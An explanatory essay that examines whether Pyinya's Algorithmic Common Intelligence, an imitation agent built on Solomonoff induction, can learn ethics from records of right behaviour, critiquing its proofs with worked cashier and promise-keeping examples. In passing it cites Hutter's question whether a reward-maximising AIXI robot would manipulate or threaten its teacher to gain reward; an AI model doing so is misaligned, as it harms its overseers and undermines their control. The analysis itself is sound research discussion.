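# Can an agent built on Solomonoff induction, with no fixed goals, learn ethics from examples of right behaviour?

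## What are Solomonoff induction and an agent without fixed goals?

Solomonoff induction, devised by Ray Solomonoff around 1960, is a mathematical method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. It considers every pattern that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as symbols arrive. The method predicts what will happen, but ethics concerns what someone should do, and philosophers have long doubted that conclusions of that kind follow from facts alone (the is–ought problem). Akira Pyinya's *Beyond Rewards and Values*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes giving the predictor a record of right behaviour, letting it work out how the record would continue, and having a machine act accordingly. The resulting agent, which Pyinya calls Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), collects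 no reward and has no final goal. Whether a predictor can learn what should be done by predicting right action depends first on what such a predictor reliably learns.

### Programs as hypotheses

In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis about a string of zeros and ones is a program that prints the string. The programs all run on one fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program written for any other computer. Each program $p$ has a starting weight of $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$, where length is measured in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain this weight as the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit of the machine's input. A given ten-bit program would come up about once in 1,024 tries. They also connect the weights to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation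 that fits the facts, because every program starts with some weight, and to Occam's preference for the simplest explanation, because the shortest programs start with the most.

The probability of a string $x$ is the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine and the star stands for any continuation. (The sum leaves out programs with surplus bits at the end, since otherwise padded copies of one program would count many times over.) A prediction is then a ratio. After $x$, the probability that the next symbol is $b$ equals

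$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Solomonoff induction learns by Bayes' rule. After each new symbol, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights so they sum to one. A program that prints one definite string gave the symbol a probability of either 1 or 0, so it is either kept or ruled out. Hypotheses can also be probabilistic, such as a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and their weights shift by degrees. Their starting weight is $2^{-K}$, where the description length $K$ is the number of bits in the shortest program for the hypothesis. A mixture of definite programs and a mixture of probabilistic hypotheses agree up to a constant factor.

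Suppose, for a small example, that only three programs exist and that the string 0101 arrives one bit at a time.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Share at the start | Share after 01 | Next bit after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: zeros forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 32/41 | 0 | none (eliminated) |
| Q: alternate 0 and 1 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 8/41 | 8/9 | 0 |
| R: alternate for four bits, then ones forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/41 | 1/9 | 1 |

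All three programs output 0 first, so the first bit doesn't change their weights. For the second bit, the mixture gives another 0 a probability of 32/41, about 78 per cent, because P predicts 0 and, as the shortest program, has most of the weight. The bit is a 1, so P drops out. Q and R agree on the third and fourth bits but differ on the fifth, where the mixture gives 8/9 to a 0 and 1/9 to a 1. If the fifth bit is a 1, Q drops out too and R has all the weight despite its length, because length determines only the starting weights.

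### What the convergence theorem guarantees

If Q is the true source, the mixture in this example puts 32/41 on the wrong symbol at the second bit and 1/9 at the fifth. The total is about 0.89, and no further error follows. Such totals have a general limit, and *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View* (Li, 2012) gives a short proof of it for sources without randomness. Let $w$ be the starting share of the true hypothesis. The mixture is a sum that includes this hypothesis, so it gives the true sequence a probability of at least $w$, however long the sequence grows. That probability is also the product of the probabilities $p$ that the mixture gives to the correct symbol at each step. The error at each step is $1-p$, and $1-p \le \ln(1/p)$, so the errors add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is 1.63 for Q. With Solomonoff's weights the limit is $K \ln 2$, or about 0.69 for each bit of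 the source's description.

Many sources contain some randomness, and then the best a predictor can do is to match the source's own probabilities. Write $\mu$ for the source. For a binary sequence $\omega$ from any computable $\mu$ with a description of $k$ bits, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state Solomonoff's theorem as follows:

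$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mu} \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \big(\mu(0\mid\omega_{<n}) - M(0\mid\omega_{<n})\big)^2 \;\le\; k \ln\sqrt{2} + O(1)$$

The left side is the expected squared difference between the two predictions, summed over an endless sequence. The right side is finite. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, it is about 347, ignoring the constant. The expected number of steps at which the mixture is off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 34,700.

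The theorem assumes that the source is computable and very little else. The symbols need not be independent of one another, and the source may change its behaviour over time. Rathmanner and Hutter consider computability a weak assumption, because every physical system we know of appears to satisfy it. The theorem does not specify when errors will occur. For a definite computable sequence, the chance of error at step $n$ lies between $2^{-K(n)}$ and a constant multiple of it, and $K(n)$ does not rise steadily with $n$. The method therefore gives a zero slightly more probability after a million ones in a row than after 982,093, because a million is the simpler number, though both probabilities are tiny. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, calls the convergence fast in one sense and slow in another, because the total number of errors is small but the probability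 of the correct symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

A second bound limits the errors made after the first $n$ symbols. It depends on how many bits it takes to describe the source to someone who already has those symbols. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a complicated image, about a million bits, that repeats forever. The bound is enormous at first but close to zero once the image has appeared, because "copy what came before" is a very short program. If the future differs greatly from the past, the past barely shortens the description, and the bound stays about where it began. In a record of right behaviour, old cases therefore help with later ones to the extent that a short program can derive the later cases from the old.

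The theorem compares $M$ only with $\mu$. Given a swindler's record, the method would converge on swindling as fast as on honesty if both took the same number of bits to describe. So if the predictor learns ethics, it is because someone chose a record of ethical behaviour.

The record contains symbols that describe situations and symbols that describe what someone did. Only the latter matter for imitation, but the ordinary bound covers both together. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic source of films is immensely complicated, and the ordinary bound grows with the complexity of the two combined. They prove another bound that depends only on the rule. If a $k$-bit program computes the label within some fixed computable time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times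 $k^3 \log^4 k$, whatever the films are. This would help if right conduct follows a fairly short rule in a very complicated world. However, the sum of the unsquared error probabilities can grow without limit, though extremely slowly, even for the rule that always answers 0. This sum stays bounded if the predictor uses a different mixture, whose programs read the films as input and print only the labels.

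No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The sum for $M$ runs over infinitely many programs, and no general test can determine whether a program that is still running will ever print the next symbol. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints $x$, but there is no way to know how far the total remains below the true value. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the method as a gold standard for practical predictors. They mention context tree weighting, a technique from data compression, as one efficient substitute.

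The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. A program for one machine can run on another with an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to any description. An interpreter of $c$ bits changes a weight by a factor of at most $2^c$. This bound is the same for every hypothesis and any amount of data, but it may be huge. In the example above, a machine on which R takes three bits and Q takes eight would give a probability of 32/33 that the fifth bit is 1, whereas the first machine gave a probability of 8/9 that it is 0. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, there is some universal machine on which its description length is 1. They call this a philosophical nuisance and ask for a "natural" machine without such built-in biases, though they also say that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. The choice matters little for long-run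 prediction, and Leike's thesis concludes that the method eventually succeeds even with terrible machines. But with a short record, such as the examples a person could actually supply, the choice of machine may determine the prediction.

### Where reward enters AIXI

So far nothing acts. Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with planning to obtain AIXI, an ideal agent, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat the theory around it as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. The agent lives for $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ it sends out an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ together with a number $r_k$, the reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the decision rule in one line:

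$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length, and the last sum weights the programs as Solomonoff induction does. Programs that don't reproduce the observations and rewards received so far contribute nothing. The rest predict what would follow from each course of action. The bracket adds up the predicted rewards from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do, on the assumption that AIXI will choose well at every later step. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

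The formula uses reward both as part of the data that the programs must reproduce and, in the bracket, to rank the actions. Without the bracket, the formula would still predict the results of every action, but there would be no values to maximise over. Rewards can be very sparse. In Hutter's chess example, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

Each program in AIXI is a hypothesis that predicts the agent's inputs and takes its actions as given. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) writes this as $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the inputs $e$ when the agent takes the actions $a$.

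A bad choice of starting weights does more damage to AIXI than to a pure predictor, because AIXI's actions affect what it sees, while a predictor receives the next symbol whatever it predicted. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", in which the starting weights strongly favour an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from some arbitrary policy (a rule that assigns an action to every history). An agent with these weights never departs from the policy, so it never receives the evidence that would correct them.

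### Three designs for right action

We might want a machine to learn to act like a cashier who notices that a customer has paid twice and gives the second payment back.

In one design, AIXI, the machine maximises a reward that someone supplies. If the designer rewards it for returning the money, it returns the money only as long as it predicts that doing so will bring the most reward, so honesty is a means to reward. Hutter lists questions about an AIXI-controlled robot let loose in society, including whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He describes these questions as largely unexplored.

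Value learning instead infers the reward from behaviour. In its best-known form, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes many cashiers, infers the reward function that their conduct seems to maximise, and then maximises that function. The designer therefore doesn't have to write down what matters. Pyinya has two objections. The first is that people have no settled criteria for situations they have never met, so there may be nothing to infer. The second, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued, is that human behaviour can be divided in more than one way into a reward function and a manner of pursuing it. One might add that the machine maximises the inferred function as forcefully as AIXI maximises its reward, so if the function is mistaken, the machine pursues the mistake with all its ability.

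The remaining design leaves out the reward function. The machine treats the record of situations and actions as a sequence and predicts the next action. In ACI, the hypotheses in the mixture are policies, and the agent carries out an action that the weighted policies predict. Pyinya likens this to case-based reasoning, in which earlier decisions guide later ones, much as in common-law courts. Machine-learning researchers call the general approach imitation learning. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) presents formal results for an imitator in a setting that never resets, so it cannot undo a mistake by starting over. An agent that ranks no outcomes has no standard for improving on its examples, and Pyinya grants that imitators have a reputation for limited intelligence because they cannot outperform the people they copy.

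An agent that predicts actions can still have a goal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that keeps a weighted mixture of policies and updates it by how well each policy predicts the agent's own actions. Up to that point it looks much like ACI, but it then uses these predictions to estimate future reward and chooses its actions by that estimate. In direct imitation, the agent acts on the prediction without estimating reward.

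An agent can have a fixed goal even without a reward channel. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version of AIXI whose environments produce only observations. Instead of a sum of rewards, the agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history. This function never changes, so the agent's goal is fixed. "Without fixed goals" therefore has to mean that the agent has neither a reward channel nor a permanent utility function.

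The distinction is more than verbal. In utility-based AIXI, the utility function selects the actions, and no amount of evidence alters it. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's original AIXI paper, holds that most if not all known facets of intelligence can take the form of maximising some utility function, and one can always write down a function that gives 1 to whatever an imitator does and 0 to everything else. But the imitator doesn't use that function to choose its actions. The function only describes its behaviour from the outside, and new examples would change both the behaviour and the description.

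An agent without fixed goals may still behave as if it had them, because some of the policies in its mixture may pursue goals of their own. AIXI's own policy is uncomputable and so is not in the mixture, but Pyinya points out that AIXItl, a version with limits on time and program length, is computable and so is included. Pyinya concludes that inverse reinforcement learning combined with AIXItl is ACI with its hypotheses restricted to policies that maximise a value. The argument establishes that goal-seeking policies are available to the agent, but their weight depends on the record. If the examples come from a shrewd trader, the shortest program that fits them may well be one that maximises profit, and as the examples accumulate the mixture will give that program nearly all the weight. The agent would then seek profit about as steadily as if someone had built the goal in, until different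 examples shifted the weights.

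## How does the ACI model choose its actions?

Pyinya set out ACI in a series of LessWrong posts and changed the rule for choosing an action over the course of the series. In the first version, the agent draws its next action at random from the policies that fit its record. Later versions give each possible future a probability of being right, but are less clear about how the agent uses those probabilities to choose an action. Pyinya withdrew one version and, in a comment under *ACI 8 Value as a Function of Possible Worlds*, warned that the older articles may contain many errors.

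### One cycle of the first version

AIXI's definition separates the agent from its environment, and reward from the rest of the input. In *Beyond Rewards and Values*, Pyinya keeps only the first separation. In cycle $k$, the agent receives an input $x_k$ and outputs an action $y_k$. Its two components are the Memory, which stores all inputs and actions so far, and the policy evaluator, which uses Solomonoff induction to give every candidate policy a probability. A policy can be as simple as printing one number forever. It can also be a reflex, a plan for maximising some value, or a combination of these. In one of Pyinya's examples, the policy checks that an action is lawful, then that it is safe, and only then weighs the energy it would use against the food it would bring.

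Pyinya describes the choice of action mostly in words. A natural way to write it down uses $w_k(\pi)$ for the weight of policy $\pi$ at the start of cycle $k$ and $h_{<k}$ for the record up to then:

$$P(y_k = y) = \sum_{\pi} w_k(\pi)\,\pi(y \mid h_{<k}, x_k)$$

The agent picks a policy at random according to the weights and takes the action that policy gives. The evaluator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, conditioning on that action.

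Suppose that only three policies exist in the cashier example. "Keep every overpayment" takes 5 bits to describe, "hand back every overpayment" takes 6, and "hand back £5 or more and keep anything smaller" takes 9. They start with 64, 32 and 4 per cent of the weight. The record then shows a cashier handing back £20. This rules out the first policy, and the weights of the other two rise to 8/9 and 1/9. If the next customer pays £2 too much, the agent hands the money back with probability 8/9 and keeps it with probability 1/9.

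This is called probability matching. It works well when the examples themselves vary. If the cashier wraps half the purchases in paper and half in plastic, the agent will do the same. But matching makes more mistakes than necessary when the agent is unsure which rule the cashier follows. If the weights are a fair estimate of how likely each rule is, an agent that always takes the likeliest action will be right 89 per cent of the time, and one that matches only $(8/9)^2 + (1/9)^2$, or 80 per cent. Matching also treats like cases differently. If the weights stay fixed and the agent draws again for each customer, the chance that ten customers who overpay by £2 all get their money back is 31 per cent. An agent that drew one policy and kept to it would have an 89 per cent chance of repaying all ten. Pyinya contrasts matching with AIXI, which always takes the best-ranked action, but gives no separate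 argument for it.

### Where the record comes from

Pyinya distinguishes two kinds of ACI by the source of their examples. In natural ACI, the record covers the lives of an organism and its ancestors, and natural selection has removed the lines that acted wrongly. Every action in the record counts as right, so every action affects the policy weights. No real animal could store the full record, so Pyinya treats living things as approximations of natural ACI that keep their past in a compressed form and lose some detail.

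In artificial ACI, people supply the examples. Pyinya defines it as an ACI agent whose policy weights depend on only part of the action sequence. That part comes from supervised stages, in which the recorded behaviour is defined as right. In Pyinya's main example, a person operates a robot and the agent learns from the recording. The agent then acts alone in an unsupervised stage. It may still use new inputs to improve its picture of the world, but its actions are not guaranteed to be right. In a later supervised stage, people judge what the agent did, save the right actions and leave out the wrong ones. The stages can come in any order, as long as a supervised stage comes first. Pyinya adds that the gap between supervised stages should be short enough that people can still turn the agent off safely.

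So the Memory of an artificial ACI agent needs something the first definition doesn't mention, a mark that separates the stretches that count as right from the rest. In the cashier example, the mark decides what happens after the agent happens to keep the £2. Without it, the evaluator would treat the agent's own action as evidence and "hand back every overpayment" would drop out. (Whether an agent may learn from its own actions at all is a separate problem.)

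Pyinya's claim that inverse reinforcement learning combined with AIXItl is just ACI restricted to value-maximising policies also depends on what the record contains. Value learning normally allows for human mistakes. If a chess player who wants to win gives away a queen by accident, a value learner can infer the wish to win, and AIXItl can then play for a win without the blunder. In ACI, the blunder rules out the policy "always play the best move", because that policy predicted a different move. Policies of the form "play to win, with occasional blunders" remain, but an agent that follows them will blunder too. The two methods also choose actions differently, because a restricted ACI agent would still draw a value at random in each cycle, whereas AIXItl maximises a single value. They coincide when the examples are free of mistakes and one value has nearly all the weight.

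### The withdrawn definition of utility

In *A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI . 1*, the first post in the numbered series, Pyinya borrows the word "precedent" from the common law for past events and behaviour that count as doing the right thing. An agent should behave in the same way as its precedents. Pyinya leaves the question of what "in the same way" means for later posts.

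In *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function*, Pyinya tried to answer it by comparing policies. The method starts with Solomonoff-style weights for all policies and updates them on a record of right behaviour. This gives a probability distribution over the policies that might lie behind the record. It then does the same for a possible future, and compares the two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$:

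$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi)\log_2\frac{P(\pi)}{Q(\pi)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, so a small divergence must mean a high utility. Nobody yet knows whether the possible future is right, so the calculation assumes that it is. Pyinya also noted that the method suits only records in which the agent follows roughly one policy throughout.

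Pyinya later put "failed approach" in the title and apologised for many errors, without listing them. Working through the definition exposes some of them. Suppose that each policy prescribes one definite action in every situation, and that the possible future extends the record. Let $m$ be the combined weight of the policies that fit the future. Updating on the future removes all the other policies and multiplies each remaining weight by $1/m$, so the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is $\log_2(1/m)$. For the £2 overpayment, this is 0.17 bits if the agent hands the money back and 3.17 bits if it keeps it. The divergence of the old distribution from the new one is infinite if the future rules out any policy.

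The definition can therefore be used in only one direction, and in that direction it adds nothing to prediction. Since $m$ is the probability that the mixture of policies gives to the actions in a future, ranking futures by smallest divergence gives the same order as ranking them by how likely their actions are.

### Likely to come next and likely to be right

Pyinya then rewrote the chapter with new definitions. A judgement function $J$ gives the value 1 to a history of doing the right thing and 0 to any other. A precedent is a history for which $J$ equals 1 at every point along the way, so a single wrong act ends it. A "world" is a history extended into the future. Its utility is the probability that it is right:

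$$U(w) = P\big(J(w)=1 \mid w\big)$$

For each future moment, the agent's goal is the world with the highest such probability. Pyinya accepts that a goal may turn out to be wrong once the agent has reached it. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the worlds it may lead to, and reward is the difference between two values. Reward and utility are thus quantities that anyone with the record could calculate, rather than inputs to the model.

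According to Theorem 1, which connects these definitions to Solomonoff induction, the goal is the most likely continuation of the precedent. If that were true, an agent could find out what is right just by predicting, as the claim about learning ethics requires.

The proof writes the judgement into the sequence after each cycle, so that a precedent becomes a string of inputs, actions and 1s. The utility of $w$ is then a fraction. Its numerator is the probability of $w$ together with a final judgement of 1, and its denominator is the probability of $w$ whatever the final judgement is. Pyinya reasons that a program of fixed length can print all the 1s, so that the judgements have a fixed effect on the probabilities. The proof expresses this effect by subtracting constants:

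$$U(w) = \frac{P(w)-C_1}{P(w)-C_2}, \qquad C_1 > C_2$$

Each additional bit of program halves the weight, so an extra piece of fixed length multiplies a probability by a fixed factor instead of subtracting from it. The numerator becomes $c_1P(w)$ and the denominator $c_2P(w)$, so $P(w)$ cancels and all futures have the same utility, $c_1/c_2$. With subtraction, the fraction does increase with $P(w)$, which would give the most likely future the highest utility. But subtraction also makes the numerator negative for long futures, which is impossible, because their probability eventually falls below any fixed constant.

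The cancellation occurs because $U(w)$ is the probability that $w$ is right given that $w$ happens, which does not depend on how likely $w$ was to happen.

For example, in the £2 case, suppose that two rules could have produced the judgements in the record. One is "everything is right", which takes 3 bits, and the other is "right only if the money goes back", which takes 10. Every recorded cashier handed the money back and every judgement is 1, so both rules fit the record perfectly. The first rule is 7 bits shorter, so it has 2^7 = 128 times the weight.

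| Possible future | Chance of coming next | "Everything is right" (weight 128/129) | "Right only if the money goes back" (weight 1/129) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hands back the £2 | 8/9, or 89% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent keeps the £2 | 1/9, or 11% | 1 | 0 | 128/129, or 99.2% |

The two futures get clearly different predictions but almost the same utility. More examples of honesty wouldn't help, because both rules predict a 1 for each of them, so the odds would still be 128 to 1 after a thousand more cases. One example of a cashier who kept the money, with the judgement 0, would eliminate the shorter rule. But by definition a precedent can't contain such an example, and in artificial ACI people leave wrong actions out of the record.

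Pyinya considers a "carefree" world in which everything is right, and argues that agents there would tend to follow simple policies, so complicated structure in the precedent makes it very unlikely that the agent lives in such a world. But the program that judges everything right can also contain the complicated rule for the actions, so the complexity of the record counts equally for both programs. The argument is partly right, because a single program can contain the cashier's rule once and use it both to predict the actions and to judge them, so the stricter judgement needs fewer extra bits. If it took 5 bits instead of 10, the odds in favour of the program that judges everything right would fall to 4 to 1. Keeping the money would still have a utility of 80 per cent, though, and the odds would again stay the same however many examples followed.

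In the table the likelier future has a slightly higher utility, but this isn't always so. Suppose a customer adds £2 on purpose for the charity box on the counter. "Hand back every overpayment" is still the shortest policy that fits the record, so the likeliest continuation is that the agent hands the money back. Some longer policy puts it in the box. Now let the stricter judging rule be "right only if the money goes where the customer meant it to go", again at 10 bits. It fits all the earlier cases, because those customers had overpaid by mistake. Putting the money in the box has a utility of 1 and handing it back has 128/129, so the goal differs from the likeliest continuation. These lists of rules are tiny, but one can choose a universal machine on which exactly these programs are the short ones and all others have almost no weight. Theorem 1 is therefore false for at least some universal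 machines, and the proof doesn't establish it for any.

### What the rationality axioms add

Pyinya also says it is easy to prove that this utility obeys John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Completeness requires that any two lotteries can be compared. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery that gives either A or C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and otherwise C is better than one that gives B with probability $p$ and otherwise C.

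The claim is correct. Real numbers can always be compared and put in order, which takes care of the first two axioms. Expected utility changes smoothly as the probabilities change, which takes care of continuity. For independence, the difference between the two lotteries is

$$\big[p\,U(A)+(1-p)\,U(C)\big]-\big[p\,U(B)+(1-p)\,U(C)\big] = p\,\big[U(A)-U(B)\big]$$

and for any positive $p$ this has the same sign as $U(A)-U(B)$. But the argument used nothing about $U$ except that it is a real number and that we rank lotteries by its expectation. The number of coins left in the till would pass, and so would $1-U$, which puts the future least likely to be right at the top. Obeying the axioms is no evidence that a utility has anything to do with ethics.

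It also doesn't show that the agent's conduct obeys them, since an agent that samples its actions will sometimes take the option with the lower utility. Pyinya's answer to whether ACI should maximise expected utility is "Not really", for two reasons. The utility function changes whenever the precedent grows, and an agent with limited computing power will change its estimate of the function whenever its computing improves. Both are good reasons to recalculate often, but they don't settle how the agent should use its current utilities when it acts. It could maximise the current function in each cycle and recalculate before the next.

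### Rightness by definition

Some of the later posts don't address how the agent chooses its actions. In *ACI 4 Seed AI Is the New Perpetual Motion Machine*, Pyinya argues that intelligent agents keep developing their own values. *ACI 5 From Human AI Co Evolution to the Evolution of Value* returns to this idea, with the values of people and AI systems evolving together. *ACI#6* removes the remaining boundary, between agent and environment, and describes agents from the outside by mutual information, which is how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. A thing's "memory" is what its present state reveals about the past, and its "prophecy" is what that state reveals about the future. A prophecy can be a forecast or an action that brings the future about. Pyinya calls this version descriptive decision theory and says it isn't meant to answer what an agent should do, so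 it can't support the claim about ethics.

*ACI 8 Value as a Function of Possible Worlds* again defines the value of a possible world as the probability that it is right, $V(w) := P(R \mid w)$, but a world now includes the agent as well as its surroundings. Value depends on the whole history, not only the present state, much as the third apple in an hour gives less satisfaction than the first. Reward becomes the difference in value between two worlds that differ in a single state. Pyinya concedes that nobody could measure this difference, because nobody can change one state and keep everything else the same. To show where the values come from, Pyinya takes the string 0101010101 as an example of right behaviour. The probability that a longer string of alternating digits is also right is then related to how likely it is that one program prints both strings. Pyinya writes that the action with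 the highest value is the most likely to be right, which is closer to maximising value than to the random draw in the first post.

A commenter compared this with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which assigns utilities to propositions. Pyinya replied that Jeffrey starts with given preferences, whereas ACI can infer preferences from examples. ACI would add this ability to ordinary decision theory, but it depends entirely on the step from "resembles the examples" to "is right", which Theorem 1 was supposed to prove.

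In *ACI 9 What Is Intelligence*, the step is a definition. If $A$ is a sequence of examples of the right thing to do and $B$ is a possible future, then

$$P(R \mid AB) = M(AB \mid A)$$

The right side is the probability, by Solomonoff induction, that $B$ comes next after $A$. A definition needs no proof, so the faults in the earlier argument no longer matter. Still, the quantity differs in several ways from how a probability of being right should behave.

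Suppose a cashier greets each customer with "hello" or "good morning", at random and equally often. Any particular series of greetings to twenty customers then has a probability of about one in a million, so by the definition it is almost certainly not the right thing to do, even though every such series is all right. The problem is that the probabilities of different futures can't add up to more than one, but any number of those futures can be right at the same time. At most, $M$ could be used to rank futures of the same length.

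The definition also ranks futures wrongly, because $B$ contains the inputs as well as the actions. Suppose that, based on the record, a fire in the shop has a probability of one in 10,000, and the cashier has a 95 per cent chance of leading the customers out if it happens. That future has a probability of 0.000095. Suppose also that there is a one per cent chance that the cashier short-changes someone on a day without a fire. That future has a probability of about 0.01, so the definition makes cheating a customer on an ordinary day roughly a hundred times as likely to be right as a proper evacuation.

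Pyinya draws one safety benefit from the definition. $P(R \mid AB)$ plays a role similar to a utility function, but no superintelligence would go to any lengths to maximise it, because $B$ describes everything the agent does, including any extravagant effort, and such effort is improbable after modest examples. This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it needs the new definition. Under the earlier utility and the two judging rules in the table, an extravagant future in which the customer gets the £2 back would have a utility of 1, the same as a modest one.

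The problem with the fire has a fairly simple fix. Pyinya already accepts that predictions from right examples alone suffer from survivorship bias, and has the agent make a second, ordinary prediction of how the physical world will behave. The agent could use that second prediction for the inputs and use the examples only to compare actions in the same situation. Given a fire, leading the customers out would then have a probability of 95 per cent, and all other responses would share the remaining 5. But the policy mixture in the first post already compares actions after a given input, without a judgement function or a utility. The percentages are predictions of what this cashier would do, so if the cashier usually ran for the door alone, the same calculation would rank that first.

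## What would count as having acquired ethics?

Calling it a mistake for the cashier to run for the door alone requires a standard other than the cashier's usual behaviour. The claim that ACI learns ethics requires such a standard too. The five tests below are this report's own, though each draws on an argument from moral philosophy or AI research.

1. Familiar cases: the agent acts rightly in situations like those in its record.
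2. New cases: it extends the record rightly to situations unlike any in it.
3. Wrong examples: it can recognise a wrong example among those it was given.
4. Reasons: it responds to whatever makes the right acts right.
5. Authority: it comes with an account of why its examples deserve to guide anyone.

The agent's designers may supply the account of authority on its behalf. The other tests concern what the agent itself can do.

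### How an agent can pass one test and fail the next

Suppose an agent learns from the record of Ruth, who made a hundred promises and kept them all. She returned borrowed ladders and turned up when she said she would. The agent borrows a drill, promises to return it on Saturday and does so, which is the right act in a familiar case. Later, on its way to an appointment it has promised to keep, it comes across an injured child whom nobody else can help. Ruth never faced an emergency, so the agent follows the rule "keep every promise", which fits her record and is shorter than the same rule with an exception. It walks on to its appointment, which is the wrong act in a new case.

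In a longer record, Ruth misses two appointments to help people who are hurt, and she refuses several times to keep a promise that would mean deceiving somebody. An agent that learns from this record stops for the child. But the record also contains an entry that its compilers should have left out, in which Ruth keeps a promise to write a friend a good reference although she knows he stole from his last employer. The agent handles most new cases well, but it treats the false reference as one more example to imitate.

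A better agent might pick out the false reference as wrong because the new employer later complained about it. No other entry in the record drew a complaint, so the agent finds the one wrong example and raises no false alarms. But it is responding to the complaint rather than the deceit, so it would approve of a lie that nobody discovered. A tester could expose this by presenting the same lie without the complaint, then the same complaint without the lie. An agent that responds to the wrong feature will misjudge some possible case, so the reasons test overlaps with the test of new cases. In a limited trial, however, an agent can pass the test of new cases and still fail the reasons test if the right feature and a stand-in for it always occur together.

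Finally, an agent might respond to deceit, need and people's reliance on its word as Ruth does at her best, while its makers have no idea why Ruth should be the model. Perhaps they chose her because her diary was easy to get. A gangster also keeps promises, including promises to hurt people, and the same method applied to his diary would produce an agent that responds to what he treats as reasons. To pass the authority test, the makers must explain why Ruth's record is the better guide. They could have an excellent answer and still build an agent that forgets to return the drill, so passing a later test doesn't guarantee passing the earlier ones.

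### ACI's own standard

In ACI, Pyinya instead measures an action by how close it comes to the perfect action, which is the result of Solomonoff induction. No real agent can compute that result. Pyinya concludes that nothing could do better at ethics than Solomonoff induction unless an oracle supplied it with ethical information from outside.

A real machine can fall short of this standard. If the ideal agent would return the drill with a probability of 98 per cent, and an approximation that needs little computing power would do so with a probability of 60 per cent, the approximation is off by 38 percentage points. But the ideal agent always gets a perfect score, because it is compared with itself. This is true whether it learns from Ruth's record, including the false reference, or from the gangster's. A machine that learned from Ruth's record but refused to write false references would score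 worse than one that wrote them.

The ideal agent wouldn't necessarily treat the false reference as a one-off, either. Suppose "keep promises unless keeping them would harm or deceive someone" takes 40 bits to encode. The false reference contradicts this rule, so the agent rejects the rule as it stands. Adding the exception "job references may deceive" takes 10 more bits, while adding an exception for that one day in Ruth's life takes 25. The general exception is 15 bits shorter, so it has 2^15 = 32,768 times the weight. Policies that follow the 40-bit rule with occasional lapses also fit, but the agent would then copy the lapses, as with the chess player's blunder.

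The ideal agent can mispredict what Ruth would do next, though the convergence theorem limits the total error of this kind. But such errors give the agent no way to find a wrong example, because every entry in the record, apart from the compilers' mistakes, is something Ruth really did. An entry can be wrong only if something other than the record determines what is right, and without such a standard the wrong-examples test is meaningless.

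Pyinya could reply that people remove wrong actions from the record of an artificial ACI agent. But then the people pass the test rather than the agent, which only receives the result. Pyinya concedes the point more directly by making an exception for an oracle, since ethical information from outside is an independent standard.

### Can examples supply the standard?

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* (now usually called the *Groundwork*), argues that examples can't "authoritatively furnish the conception of morality", because we must first test any example by moral principles to find out whether it deserves to serve as a pattern. He says we must compare even the Christ of the Gospels with our ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as good. In the preface, Kant adds that a precept with even the slightest basis in experience may be a practical rule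 but never a moral law, because a moral law is absolutely necessary and binds every rational being, not only humans. By this reasoning, whatever ACI inferred from Ruth's record would be a practical rule at best, however long the record grew.

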